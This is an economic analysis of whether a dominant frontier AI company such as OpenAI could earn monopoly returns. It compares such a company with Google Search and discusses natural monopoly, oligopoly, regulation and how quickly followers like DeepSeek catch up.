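# Could a dominant AI provider earn monopoly returns? Market structure, competition from Google and others, and the debt that expected revenue can support

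## What monopoly returns are and which market is in question

A monopoly return is profit well above the cost of capital that a firm sustains for years because rivals cannot compete it away. Google has earned one from web search. Whether a company selling frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) could do the same is a question in industrial economics, which studies how costs, customers and the number of sellers shape prices and profits. The technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *How will OpenAI compete?* that the four largest cloud companies spent about $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and planned to spend at least $650 billion in 2026. The companies will recover much of that only if the models running on the equipment earn a good deal. People who expect a single winner usually have OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in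 mind.

### Revenue, profit and economic profit

Arguments about AI's prospects often slide from large revenue to large profit, and from there to monopoly. Revenue is simply what customers pay. Accounting profit is what remains after the firm has paid its staff and suppliers and allowed for the wear on its equipment. Neither figure takes account of what investors could have earned by putting their money somewhere else at similar risk. Economists treat that forgone return as a cost, the cost of capital, and subtract it:

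economic profit = profit − (cost of capital × capital invested)

(Profit here means profit before interest payments, since the cost of capital already includes what lenders require.)

Suppose an AI company earns $50 billion in profit a year on $500 billion invested in data centres, chips and research. If its capital costs 10% a year, that cost is also $50 billion, so its economic profit is zero. The company would be among the most profitable in the world by the usual accounting, but its investors would have earned no more than they could have elsewhere. If it had earned the same $50 billion on $100 billion of capital, its economic profit would have been $40 billion.

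Competition regulators use the same benchmark. *Appendix C*, a 2025 analysis of Google's profitability by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), defines a "normal" profit as the minimum that keeps labour and capital in their current use over the long run. The reasoning is that persistently higher profits attract new firms, or lead existing rivals to expand, until prices only just cover firms' costs, including the cost of capital. If higher profits last for many years, something is probably keeping rivals out.

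A high return is not necessarily a monopoly return. The CMA notes that an innovative firm can earn high returns for as long as its advantage lasts, so it considers both how large the excess return is and how long it persists. By that standard, one very profitable year after a successful model release would not count as a monopoly return, and early losses would not rule one out.

Return on capital is also harder to measure for AI companies than for most. Accountants usually write off research spending in the year it occurs, so a balance sheet can leave out much of what a firm has invested. When the CMA treated an extra 10–20% of Google's annual research spending as an investment lasting five years, Google's return on capital fell only from 42% to 40%. The correction would presumably be much larger for a young company that spends most of its money on research and training.

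### Market power and the Lerner index

Market power is the ability to keep price above marginal cost without losing most customers. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI company it consists mostly of inference, the computing needed to run a trained model and answer a request. The standard measure of market power is the Lerner index, after the economist Abba Lerner, who set it out in 1934:

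L = (price − marginal cost) / price

The index is zero when price equals marginal cost and approaches one when marginal cost is tiny compared with price.

How high a firm can push the index depends on how readily its customers leave. Suppose a firm raises its price by 1%. It gains 1% of the price on every sale it keeps and loses the whole margin (price minus marginal cost) on every sale it loses. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales the firm loses for each 1% increase in price. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss balance, so price = *e* × (price − marginal cost), which rearranges to L = 1/*e*.

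Suppose a monthly subscription costs $16 to serve. If a 1% price rise drives away 5% of sales, the most profitable price is $20 and the index is 0.2. If it drives away only 2%, the most profitable price is $32 and the index is 0.5. The relevant elasticity is that of demand for an individual firm's product. People might be very reluctant to give up AI assistants altogether but quick to switch to another that works about as well, in which case no seller has much market power.

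Market power can also exist without economic profit, because the margin on each sale has to cover fixed costs. Suppose the firm charging $32 has ten million subscribers, so it collects $1.92 billion a year above marginal cost. If model development and capital cost it $2 billion a year, it makes an economic loss despite a Lerner index of 0.5.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, give a homely version of the problem. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone builds a second one and the two compete, the price falls to marginal cost and neither owner ever recovers the cost of the building. So a firm with large fixed costs needs some margin over marginal cost merely to survive, and finding such a margin at an AI company is weak evidence of monopoly returns. (The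 example also illustrates a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more.)

### Google Search as the yardstick

Google Search is the obvious comparison for AI companies, partly because regulators and courts have examined it so closely. In 2024 Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion and operating profit of $112 billion, a margin of 32%. The Google Services segment, which includes search, YouTube, Android and the Chrome browser, had an operating profit of $121 billion on revenue of $305 billion, a margin of 40%. Google does not publish a margin for search alone, but the CMA obtained the company's internal figures and found that search's margin was higher still.

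To estimate Google Services' return on capital, the CMA made assumptions that would lower the result. It assigned the segment all of Alphabet's operating assets, about $265 billion, and about $10.5 billion of central costs that Alphabet does not assign to any segment. The return was still 42%, compared with a cost of capital between 10% and 15%. Those figures give an economic profit of roughly $71 billion to $84 billion for a single year.

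Alphabet's return on capital averaged 38% over ten years. A 2020 CMA study put the return on search well above 40% and found that Google's advertising prices were 30–40% higher than those of Microsoft's Bing for comparable searches. Google has held more than 90% of the UK market among traditional search engines for at least 15 years, according to the CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025). The CMA attributes this lasting share to barriers that reinforce each other: agreements that make Google the default on phones and browsers, user data, the cost of indexing the web, and a scale in advertising that smaller rivals cannot offer.

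Alphabet earned its high returns from search despite investing heavily, spending $116 billion on property and equipment and $134 billion on research and development in the three years to 2024. The cost of AI infrastructure alone therefore does not rule out monopoly returns. Those returns depend on how much profit the capital brings in and whether rivals can compete that profit away. To match search, an AI company would have to earn roughly three or four times its cost of capital for a decade.

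In August 2024 a federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully monopolized search. The court found that Google charged "supracompetitive prices" for search text ads, conduct that "has allowed Google to earn monopoly profits", as quoted in slides in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. In September 2025 the court declined to break the company up. According to the CMA, it barred exclusive default deals and required Google to share some search data with competitors.

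Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding, and argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

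The appeal could change the legal result without changing the economics much. American law allows a firm to have a monopoly but forbids it to gain or keep one by shutting rivals out. The CMA found that Google had substantial and entrenched market power without finding or assuming any wrongdoing. An AI company could likewise earn monopoly returns lawfully by being better or cheaper than anyone else for a long time.

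### Which part of the AI industry

"The AI industry" is several markets stacked on top of each other. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, a summary of research by the economist Andrea Asoni and colleagues, lists five layers:

- chip manufacture, where the Taiwanese company TSMC leads
- chip design, where Nvidia does
- computing infrastructure, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out through their clouds
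- foundation models, the large general-purpose models that firms train once and then adapt to many uses
- applications, the products built on those models, with roughly 1,600 active firms

A monopoly in one layer of the industry does not carry over to the next. Evans observes that TSMC has a de facto monopoly on the most advanced chips but little or no control over the products that run on them. Customers of an online service rarely know which cloud it uses, and he expects the same of the models inside other companies' software. A supplier's monopoly can also reduce the profits of the firms that buy from it, because its high prices raise their costs. Nvidia could earn enormous returns from AI while every company that trains models struggles to cover its cost of capital.

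The market in question is AI models and the assistants built directly on them. Companies sell these in two main ways. They offer the public an assistant such as ChatGPT and earn money from subscriptions or advertising. They also charge other firms by usage for access through an API, a programming interface that lets those firms' software send requests to the model. Readiness to switch providers may differ between people who use an app on their phones and engineers who can redirect a company's requests to another model.

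Goldstein and Salib also confine their analysis to general-purpose models and acknowledge that this leaves out the effects of one company owning several layers. The omission matters most for Google, which designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and puts them into products that billions of people already use. Its profit from models is hard to isolate because Alphabet records much of the cost of developing its general AI models at group level, outside any segment's results.

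The boundary with search is also unclear. In its 2025 decision, the CMA counted the AI-written answers in Google's results as part of search but left out the Gemini assistant, because the evidence on how people used it was mixed and the assistant sector was still small and changing fast. It said it might reconsider leaving Gemini out.

The market has few main sellers. OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT, the assistant that started the AI boom. Google develops Gemini at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells mostly to businesses and programmers. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta has built an assistant into its apps, which include Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft sells Copilot, an assistant for office work that has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba, with its Qwen family, publish open-weight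 models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Estimates differ on how many of these firms compete at the very top. Goldstein and Salib name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and "maybe xAI", while Evans, writing in February 2026, counted about half a dozen organisations with roughly equivalent models. On either count the market is an oligopoly, meaning that a few firms supply it and each is large enough to affect the price.

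### What would have to be true

For one of those firms to earn what Google earned in search, a chain of claims has to hold:

1. Costs favour one producer over several.
2. A technical lead lasts, so that rivals do not match each new model within months.
3. Users attract users, because the product becomes more valuable as more people use it or because their use yields data that improves it.
4. Customers cannot easily leave.
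5. A large share of users turns into a large revenue.
6. That revenue exceeds all costs, including the cost of capital.
7. Lenders will advance money against the expected result, so that the firm can keep building until the profits arrive.

Some of the links are stricter requirements than others. Each of the first four describes a way to hold off rivals, and great strength in one might make up for weakness in another. Nothing can substitute for the sixth, which is close to the definition of monopoly returns. The seventh differs because a lender needs only to be repaid, whether or not the borrower is a monopolist.

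AI companies could have very large revenue without earning monopoly returns. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and very thin margins, but sell so much that their profits are still large by today's standards. A company with $1 trillion of revenue and a 5% margin would make $50 billion a year, but if it had invested $500 billion at a 10% cost of capital, it would make no economic profit. Evans considers a future closer to the market for airliners, where each generation costs more to develop and only a couple of manufacturers can keep up. He thinks such an oligopoly could settle at high margins or at low ones, especially if some of its members use their models mainly to support other businesses.

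## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

The simplest reason to expect a single winner in AI is that duplication wastes money. Once one company has trained an excellent model, a second company that trains a similar one spends the same money again, and customers have to pay for both. If having one producer saves enough, the biggest seller should also be the cheapest, and it should keep growing. Several economists and lawyers have argued that frontier AI works this way.

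### The condition on costs

Let C(Q) be the lowest cost at which a firm can produce a quantity Q. A market is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

for every way of dividing the quantity that customers want, Q, into two smaller amounts, Q1 and Q2. (The same must hold for divisions among more than two firms.) Economists call such a cost function subadditive. The condition compares total costs and nothing else. Prices and profits do not appear in it.

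The argument that frontier AI is a natural monopoly rests on two premises. Training a model has a large fixed cost, F, however many questions the model answers, and answering each question adds a small cost, c. The total cost of answering Q questions is therefore F + cQ, and the average cost is F/Q + c, which falls as Q grows. If two firms each train a model and divide the market, together they spend 2F + cQ, which is F more than one firm would. On these premises, the condition for natural monopoly holds for any training cost above zero, though how much that matters remains open.

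Suppose training costs $10 billion a year and customers want 100 billion units of output, where a unit is some fixed amount of text. At 50 cents a unit, inference costs $50 billion. One firm can supply the whole market for $60 billion, while two spend $70 billion between them. The cost to any single firm depends on its share of the market:

| Share of the market | Training | Inference | Total cost | Cost per unit |
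|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10bn | $50bn | $60bn | $0.60 |
| 50% | $10bn | $25bn | $35bn | $0.70 |
| 20% | $10bn | $10bn | $20bn | $1.00 |
| 10% | $10bn | $5bn | $15bn | $1.50 |

Two equal firms can both survive if customers will pay a small premium for a product that suits them, 70 cents instead of the 60 a single supplier could have charged for a standard one. Survival is harder for a second firm with a smaller share. A company with a fifth of the market needs a dollar a unit to break even, while a rival with the other four-fifths needs only 62.5 cents. The waste to society is $10 billion in either case, but it handicaps a small firm much more than an equal competitor.

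Customers seem to care about the differences between models. Goldstein and Salib note that some people find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code. They think many customers could keep paying for two or more indefinitely, even if one is cheaper or better on average. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all growing, and attributes their growth to scale, ecosystem and premium strategies. The researchers also warned that this coexistence might fade as the market's expansion slows and capital becomes harder to raise.

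### What economists concluded before and after GPT-4 lost its lead

Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, made this argument about machine learning in general before ChatGPT's success. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), he found that some applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are very high and network effects are strong. But in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, he concedes that the fixed costs of software are "in absolute terms, not all that high" compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating them wastes less.

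A year later, Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied the idea to large language models in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, while competition behind the frontier would be intense. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $100 million or more to train, was well ahead of all other models. Vipra and Korinek wrote that a single producer would be efficient in the ideal case, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs, but would also gain substantial market power. They judged that costs on the order of the $1.2 billion Microsoft had reportedly spent on a supercomputer for OpenAI would not deter entry for long. They expected the barrier to entry to become truly significant only with larger models.

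In 2024, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of RAND, an American research organisation, drew up general criteria for natural monopoly and adapted them to foundation models. Coggle's outline of their study, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, lists the criteria as product homogeneity, economies of scale, sunk cost, network effects and economies of scope. They class computing equipment, training data and research as fixed costs, and inference as a less significant variable cost.

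Sunk cost, money a firm cannot recover by leaving the market, belongs on that list because a natural monopoly does not always earn a monopoly return. In the theory of contestable markets, developed by William Baumol and other economists around 1980, a newcomer that can recover its outlay will enter whenever the monopolist raises its price above average cost, take some profit and leave again. The threat of entry is enough to keep the price down. AI fits this theory only in part. A company can resell chips or rent them out, but few customers will pay much for a model that newer ones have overtaken. The OECD also considers the critical issue to be whether AI markets will remain contestable over time.

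By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request (Korinek and Vipra, *Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024). OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's in such a comparison, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The market seemed close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost.

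The two economists changed their forecast much more than their account of costs. They still found high fixed costs and significant economies of scale, but now wrote that these "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future". The revision is sensible, because the arrival of 16 rivals disproved the idea that GPT-4's lead was secure but did not show that it costs less for 16 companies to pay for training than for one to do so.

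Fierce competition is roughly what we should expect in a natural monopoly before the losing firms leave the market. Korinek and Vipra compare AI to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms entered, lost money for years in the hope of dominating, and mostly disappeared in a shake-out. They saw early signs of a similar shake-out in AI in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for these deals was that the start-ups realised rising investment requirements leave room for fewer firms.

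OpenAI's accounts would also fit a shake-out. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). But a healthy company investing for growth might also show losses on this scale, which is how Goldstein and Salib interpret the losses of frontier companies. Anthropic's results count against the gloomier reading. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion, according to a commentary on the document it filed before its planned share sale (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If only one firm in the market could ever cover its costs, a company with a rival as large as OpenAI should not have achieved that result.

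### Training cost and the size of demand

Goldstein and Salib's main reply to the natural-monopoly argument is that training costs look large but are small relative to potential demand, and they hold that this ratio is what matters for natural monopoly. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and they put the cost of inference for ChatGPT's users at around $5 billion. They compare these costs with the more than $13 billion of revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. They argue that if a $1 billion investment gives a company access to so much revenue, the cost does not shut anyone out of the market.

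Their own figures satisfy the formal condition. One firm would spend $6 billion and two would spend $7 billion, which is the worked example above at a tenth of the scale. Revenue has no bearing on that comparison. It determines how many firms can afford to stay in the market, and for this there is a separate test. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a paper on automation, a supplier trains a model only if

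(price − marginal cost) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost

where the usage is discounted to its present value. On Goldstein and Salib's numbers, revenue exceeds the cost of inference by $8 billion, enough to pay for eight $1 billion models if the newcomers did not push prices down (which of course they would). So the reply explains well why several firms can survive. It does not refute subadditivity.

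The two authors come close to conceding this with their example of a nineteenth-century railway whose construction cost halves every eight months. A second line would still be wasteful in the strict sense, because the first company could carry everyone more efficiently. But within a few years the waste would be trivial, and even a slightly better service would justify it. This argument is stronger than the comparison with revenue because it holds even if one producer is cheapest, as long as the saving is small. It depends on followers being able to match a leader's earlier model at a small fraction of the cost.

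The size of the fixed cost also depends on what one counts, and a single successful training run is the narrowest definition. Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates usually leave out the trial runs that lead to the final one, and a company also has to pay its researchers and start on the next model almost at once. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and operating loss imply costs of nearly $21 billion for the quarter, compared with $6 billion for a whole year in Goldstein and Salib's illustration. Some of the difference comes from inference for a larger business. But spending on research and experiments does not depend on how many questions people ask, so a rival would have to duplicate much of it.

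The extra cost of a second firm, as a share of what one firm would spend, is

F / (F + cQ)

which is simply the proportion of a single supplier's costs that is fixed. In the worked example it is one-sixth. If research and training made up half of all costs, a second firm would raise the industry's bill by 50%, and customers would have to value variety a great deal to make that worthwhile.

If the other premise is false and answers are not cheap, the case for a natural monopoly becomes weaker instead of stronger. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, observe that serving one more user costs a browser company almost nothing, whereas every use of an AI model costs something. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, about 55% of its $16.286 billion revenue,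 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The larger the share of an AI company's computing bill that comes from answering customers, the less one giant supplier can save.

A positive marginal cost also limits how much growth can lower average cost. In the worked example, average cost falls from 60 cents at 100 billion units to 55 cents at 200 billion and 51 cents at a trillion, but it can never fall below the marginal cost of 50 cents. If demand kept growing and training costs stayed fixed, the largest firm's cost advantage would eventually become negligible.

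### Capacity limits and economies of scope

Average cost might even start to rise again. If Goldstein and Salib's ping-pong-ball factory is running at full capacity and people want more balls, a second firm may be able to make the next one more cheaply than the first firm can. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, and they turned out not to be natural monopolies.

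The analogy with AI is imperfect because a factory is both the fixed cost and the limit on output, whereas a company can copy a trained model onto as many machines as it can buy or rent. Korinek and Vipra describe trained models as non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A shortage of chips makes answers more expensive, but the company doesn't have to retrain the model to serve more customers.

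Capacity limits undermine a natural monopoly only if one large firm pays more to expand than two smaller ones would. Suppose rapid growth brings extra costs, such as premium prices for power and waste in badly run data centres, that rise with the square of a firm's output. If these came to $24 billion for a firm serving the whole market, they would come to $6 billion for a firm serving half of it. Two firms would therefore save $12 billion in extra costs but spend $10 billion training a second model, reducing total spending from $84 billion to $82 billion.

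Some limits would constrain one large company more than several smaller ones, such as a local grid that cannot connect another building or managers who already have too much to oversee. A worldwide chip shortage would constrain several companies too, because they would be bidding for the same chips. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic alone has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, and he expects it to need more. A sole supplier would need far more capacity than that. It is hard to say whether it would get a discount for its size or run into limits that several companies could have avoided.

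The cost argument for a natural monopoly rests on economies of scope as well as scale. Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate specialists could. Vipra and Korinek expect these to be very large, because the same model can plan a holiday or find errors in a program with only minor changes. After the initial training, a company can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples from one field. Suppose the initial training costs $10 billion and fine-tuning costs $1 billion each for law and medicine. One company could build both products for $12 billion, while two specialists that each started from nothing would spend $22 billion in total.

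But the specialists can pay for access to another company's model and adapt it, and they often already have the data they need. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a healthcare provider, which holds records of past treatment that OpenAI would have to buy. Economies of scope therefore favour having few general models, but the owners of those models don't have to run the legal and medical businesses too. Economies of scope also make it hard for a company to survive on a model trained for only one field, since the owner of a general model can spread its costs over many fields.

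### A lasting oligopoly

A market that is too expensive for many firms may still have room for more than one. A summary of an interview with Narechania, *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, mentions that AI might move towards either natural monopoly or natural oligopoly. The economist John Sutton's book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) gives the best-known explanation of why a few firms continue to dominate some industries however large those industries become.

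Sutton distinguished between fixed costs that technology imposes and fixed costs that firms choose. A steel mill has to be a certain size to be efficient. As the steel market grows, it has room for more mills, and the largest companies' share can fall. In other industries, firms choose to spend on research or advertising because it makes customers willing to pay more for their products. This spending earns more in a larger market. If a growing market were full of small firms, one of them could spend far more than the rest, make a much better product and take many of their customers. The others would have to spend more too or leave the market, so fixed costs grow with the market and the number of firms need not increase.

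A simple model makes the difference clear. Customers spend a total of S on the product, and N identical firms choose how much to supply. Each firm then earns S/N² above its marginal costs, because it has 1/N of the sales and its Lerner index is also 1/N. New firms enter until that margin no longer covers the fixed cost F, so the number of firms is

N = √(S/F), rounded down

With $100 billion of customer spending and a fixed cost of $10 billion per firm, the market supports three firms. If customer spending rises to $400 billion and the fixed cost stays the same, the market supports six. If firms respond to the larger market by raising their fixed costs to $40 billion each, it still supports only three.

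AI developers have good reason to behave as Sutton described, because more computing power has predictably produced better models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems grew about threefold each year over 15 years. They argue that the number of firms a market of a given size can support is therefore shrinking fast. The market is growing too, and they do not claim to know whether it will grow faster than the cost of computing. In the model above, if the fixed cost tripled from $10 billion to $30 billion while customers' spending doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion, the number of firms would fall from three to two.

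The squeeze depends on customers choosing higher-quality products. In a later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton showed that an industry can remain fragmented if it consists of niches that each need their own research, because outspending rivals in one niche gives a firm no advantage in the others. General-purpose models seem closer to the opposite case, because an improvement in the underlying model tends to help in many fields at once. But if most customers found a cheaper model good enough for their work, firms would have much less reason to outspend each other.

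Evans compares AI to chip manufacturing as well as airliners. Under Rock's law, the cost of an advanced chip factory doubles every four years. Dozens of companies once made the most advanced chips, and now only TSMC does. Evans suggests that if AI goes the same way, being among the leaders will probably require a couple of hundred billion dollars of infrastructure a year. The threefold annual growth that Korinek and Vipra cite is much faster than Rock's law, with a doubling about every seven to eight months. They expect it to slow eventually because no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

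These comparisons don't show how many firms would be left, since rising fixed costs produced one leader in advanced chips and two in large airliners. AI may follow neither pattern. Evans allows that the world may end up with a huge number of models of many kinds and sizes, some running free on people's own devices. In that case, he writes, an oligopoly of AI infrastructure would make as little sense as an oligopoly of SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

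A lasting oligopoly would not guarantee monopoly returns either, because firms with considerable market power could still spend nearly all the proceeds on keeping up with each other. If the three firms share a $100 billion market equally and have margins of a third, each earns about $11.1 billion above its marginal costs. If each then spends $10 billion on research and training, including the cost of capital, its economic profit is only about $1.1 billion.

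The three firms do much better if the market is slightly too small to support a fourth. At $150 billion, each earns $16.7 billion above marginal costs, which leaves $6.7 billion of economic profit after fixed costs. A fourth firm would reduce each firm's margin to $9.4 billion, less than the entrant's fixed cost, so it stays out. The three could earn excess returns for years without colluding or breaking any law. Each would also be tempted to spend some of the excess on a better model to take customers from the other two.

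### Utility regulation or leaving the profits alone

Governments have usually dealt with natural monopolies, such as railways and electricity grids, by accepting a single supplier and controlling what it charges. American regulators typically add up the company's operating costs and the wear on its equipment, allow a fair return on the capital invested, and set prices to cover the total. Narechania suggested similar regulation of rates and service for machine learning where it proves to be a natural monopoly. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek wrote that producers of the most advanced models might need to be "regulated akin to public utilities", with reasonable prices, quality standards and equal access for customers. By 2024 they mainly borrowed the rule that a utility must treat similar customers alike.

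Full utility regulation would eliminate monopoly returns almost by definition. In the worked example, an unregulated monopolist that charged 80 cents a unit and kept all its customers would earn $20 billion above its costs. A regulator would aim for 60 cents, which would just cover the company's costs, including the cost of capital. (A price equal to marginal cost, 50 cents, would leave it $10 billion short every year.) The company would get some security in exchange, since regulators normally let a utility recover the costs they judge reasonable.

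This arrangement can encourage companies to build too much. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company has this incentive when its permitted profit depends on its capital and the permitted return exceeds the cost of that capital. The problem could be serious in AI, where the industry already spends hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

Goldstein and Salib object mainly because they think regulation would hurt innovation. A regulator would have to specify what a good model is, or choose among companies that promise to build one, and they think nobody can forecast the technology well enough to do either. They would instead let many companies make large bets to find out which approach works, though most of the bets will fail. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that innovation is greatest when firms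 face enough competition to push them to innovate but can still profit from what they invent. So even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they would advise doing nothing, "at least for now".

Under a policy of patience, a leader could earn very high returns, but only until cheaper models caught up and it had to innovate again. If its lead lasted, the policy would leave those returns untouched, and some advocates of early regulation fear that a consolidated monopolist would be politically much harder to regulate. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* disagrees with them, arguing that durable market power has not yet appeared after several years of investigation and investment.

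A strict finding on natural monopoly might not settle the matter. McNish (2026), in the *Vermont Law Review*, complains that the concept has become a "unicorn" that exists only in theory, and proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate a product as a natural monopoly. McNish also uses the revised theory to clarify the roles of milder measures against large technology companies, such as nondiscrimination rules and separating a company's different businesses.

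Most of the milder measures would affect returns less directly than price control. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2023) lists industrial policy, public options and cooperative governance alongside the law of utilities. A public option, meaning a government-provided model, would limit what private companies could charge if it were good enough to attract their customers. Goldstein and Salib doubt that it would be, because the government would compete for the same scarce engineers and chips as everyone else. Cooperative governance need not reduce a company's profits, but it would give them to users instead of outside shareholders, who might then be unwilling to fund the next model.

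Goldstein and Salib also point out that these tools conflict. Utility regulation accepts a single seller and tries to constrain its conduct, while a public option or a subsidised rival is meant to create a second seller. With the costs in the worked example, a government that regulates a monopoly can aim for 60 cents a unit, while one that brings in an equal competitor has to accept at least 70. Adding the competitor makes sense only if rivalry improves the models, or lowers the cost of running them, by enough to outweigh the difference.

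## How long a technical lead lasts

Even if costs leave room for several producers, one of them could earn monopoly returns if its model stayed better than the others for long enough. Suppose a company spends $3 billion developing a model and earns $500 million a month above marginal cost until a rival matches it. The company earns $12 billion if the rival takes two years. If the rival takes only six months, the company just recovers its $3 billion and has to spend again to regain the lead.

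A series of short leads can be as valuable as one long lead if the revenue from each covers the cost of developing the next and leaves a profit. Fast followers threaten this strategy by matching the leader's earlier model some months later at much lower cost.

### How followers catch up

Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two years. It would still cost almost $600 million in six months, so falling costs alone don't make it cheap to match a recent model.

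Extra computing also buys less and less improvement. A language model learns by predicting text, and its error falls as a power law of the computing used to train it:

E = k × C^(−α)

Here E is the error, C is the computing, and k and α are constants. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) puts α at about 0.05, so ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing therefore has an error only about 12% higher. That difference can still matter a lot, since a slightly better predictor may solve problems that the other gets wrong, but the leader has paid ten times as much for computing to get it.

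A follower's disadvantage in computing can be converted into time. Suppose the leader's effective computing (the amount it uses, adjusted for better methods) grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the follower always has 1/*r* as much. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lag = ln *r* / ln *g* years

If computing triples each year and better methods multiply its effect by 2.8 each year, *g* is about 8.5. A follower with a third of the leader's computing is then about six months behind, and one with a tenth is about 13 months behind.

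The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That sevenfold disadvantage would put Chinese companies about 11 months behind. National totals only roughly indicate how much computing power any one company can use, particularly because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Still, most measured gaps are much shorter than 11 months, which suggests that followers benefit from something besides their own chips.

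Competitors can learn some of a leader's methods for free from public technical reports. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) lists the published techniques that made the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model efficient. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it with less precise arithmetic, which needs less hardware. Staff who change jobs also bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed, and this can save their new employer the cost of repeating them.

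Distillation is a more direct way to copy. The follower sends a stronger model many requests, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would cost $200,000 at $10 per million tokens, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The follower still needs a capable model to start from, and that model improves mainly on the subjects covered by the requests. The leader can forbid distillation and close suspicious accounts, but it has to show customers the answers they pay for. Distillation is much less useful for overtaking the leader, because the answers reflect only what the leader's model can already do.

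### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5 million figure

The best-known case of fast following is DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. On the research firm SemiAnalysis's composite of four benchmarks, it scored 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. DeepSeek estimated in its technical report that training cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

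Grogan says DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, for under $6 million, and he thinks this refutes the idea that frontier AI has to be expensive. He compares the figure with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that training a frontier model would cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026, and concludes that DeepSeek trained its model for about a thousandth of that amount.

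The comparison is unfair to the American companies. DeepSeek's report said the figure covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying a large stock of chips rather than renting them by the hour. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He runs a competitor, but his numbers are plausible. If the older model cost $30 million, then at the eight-month halving rate, matching it seven to ten months later would cost between $13 million and $16 million. DeepSeek's figure was two or three times lower than that, which is impressive but far short of a thousandfold difference.

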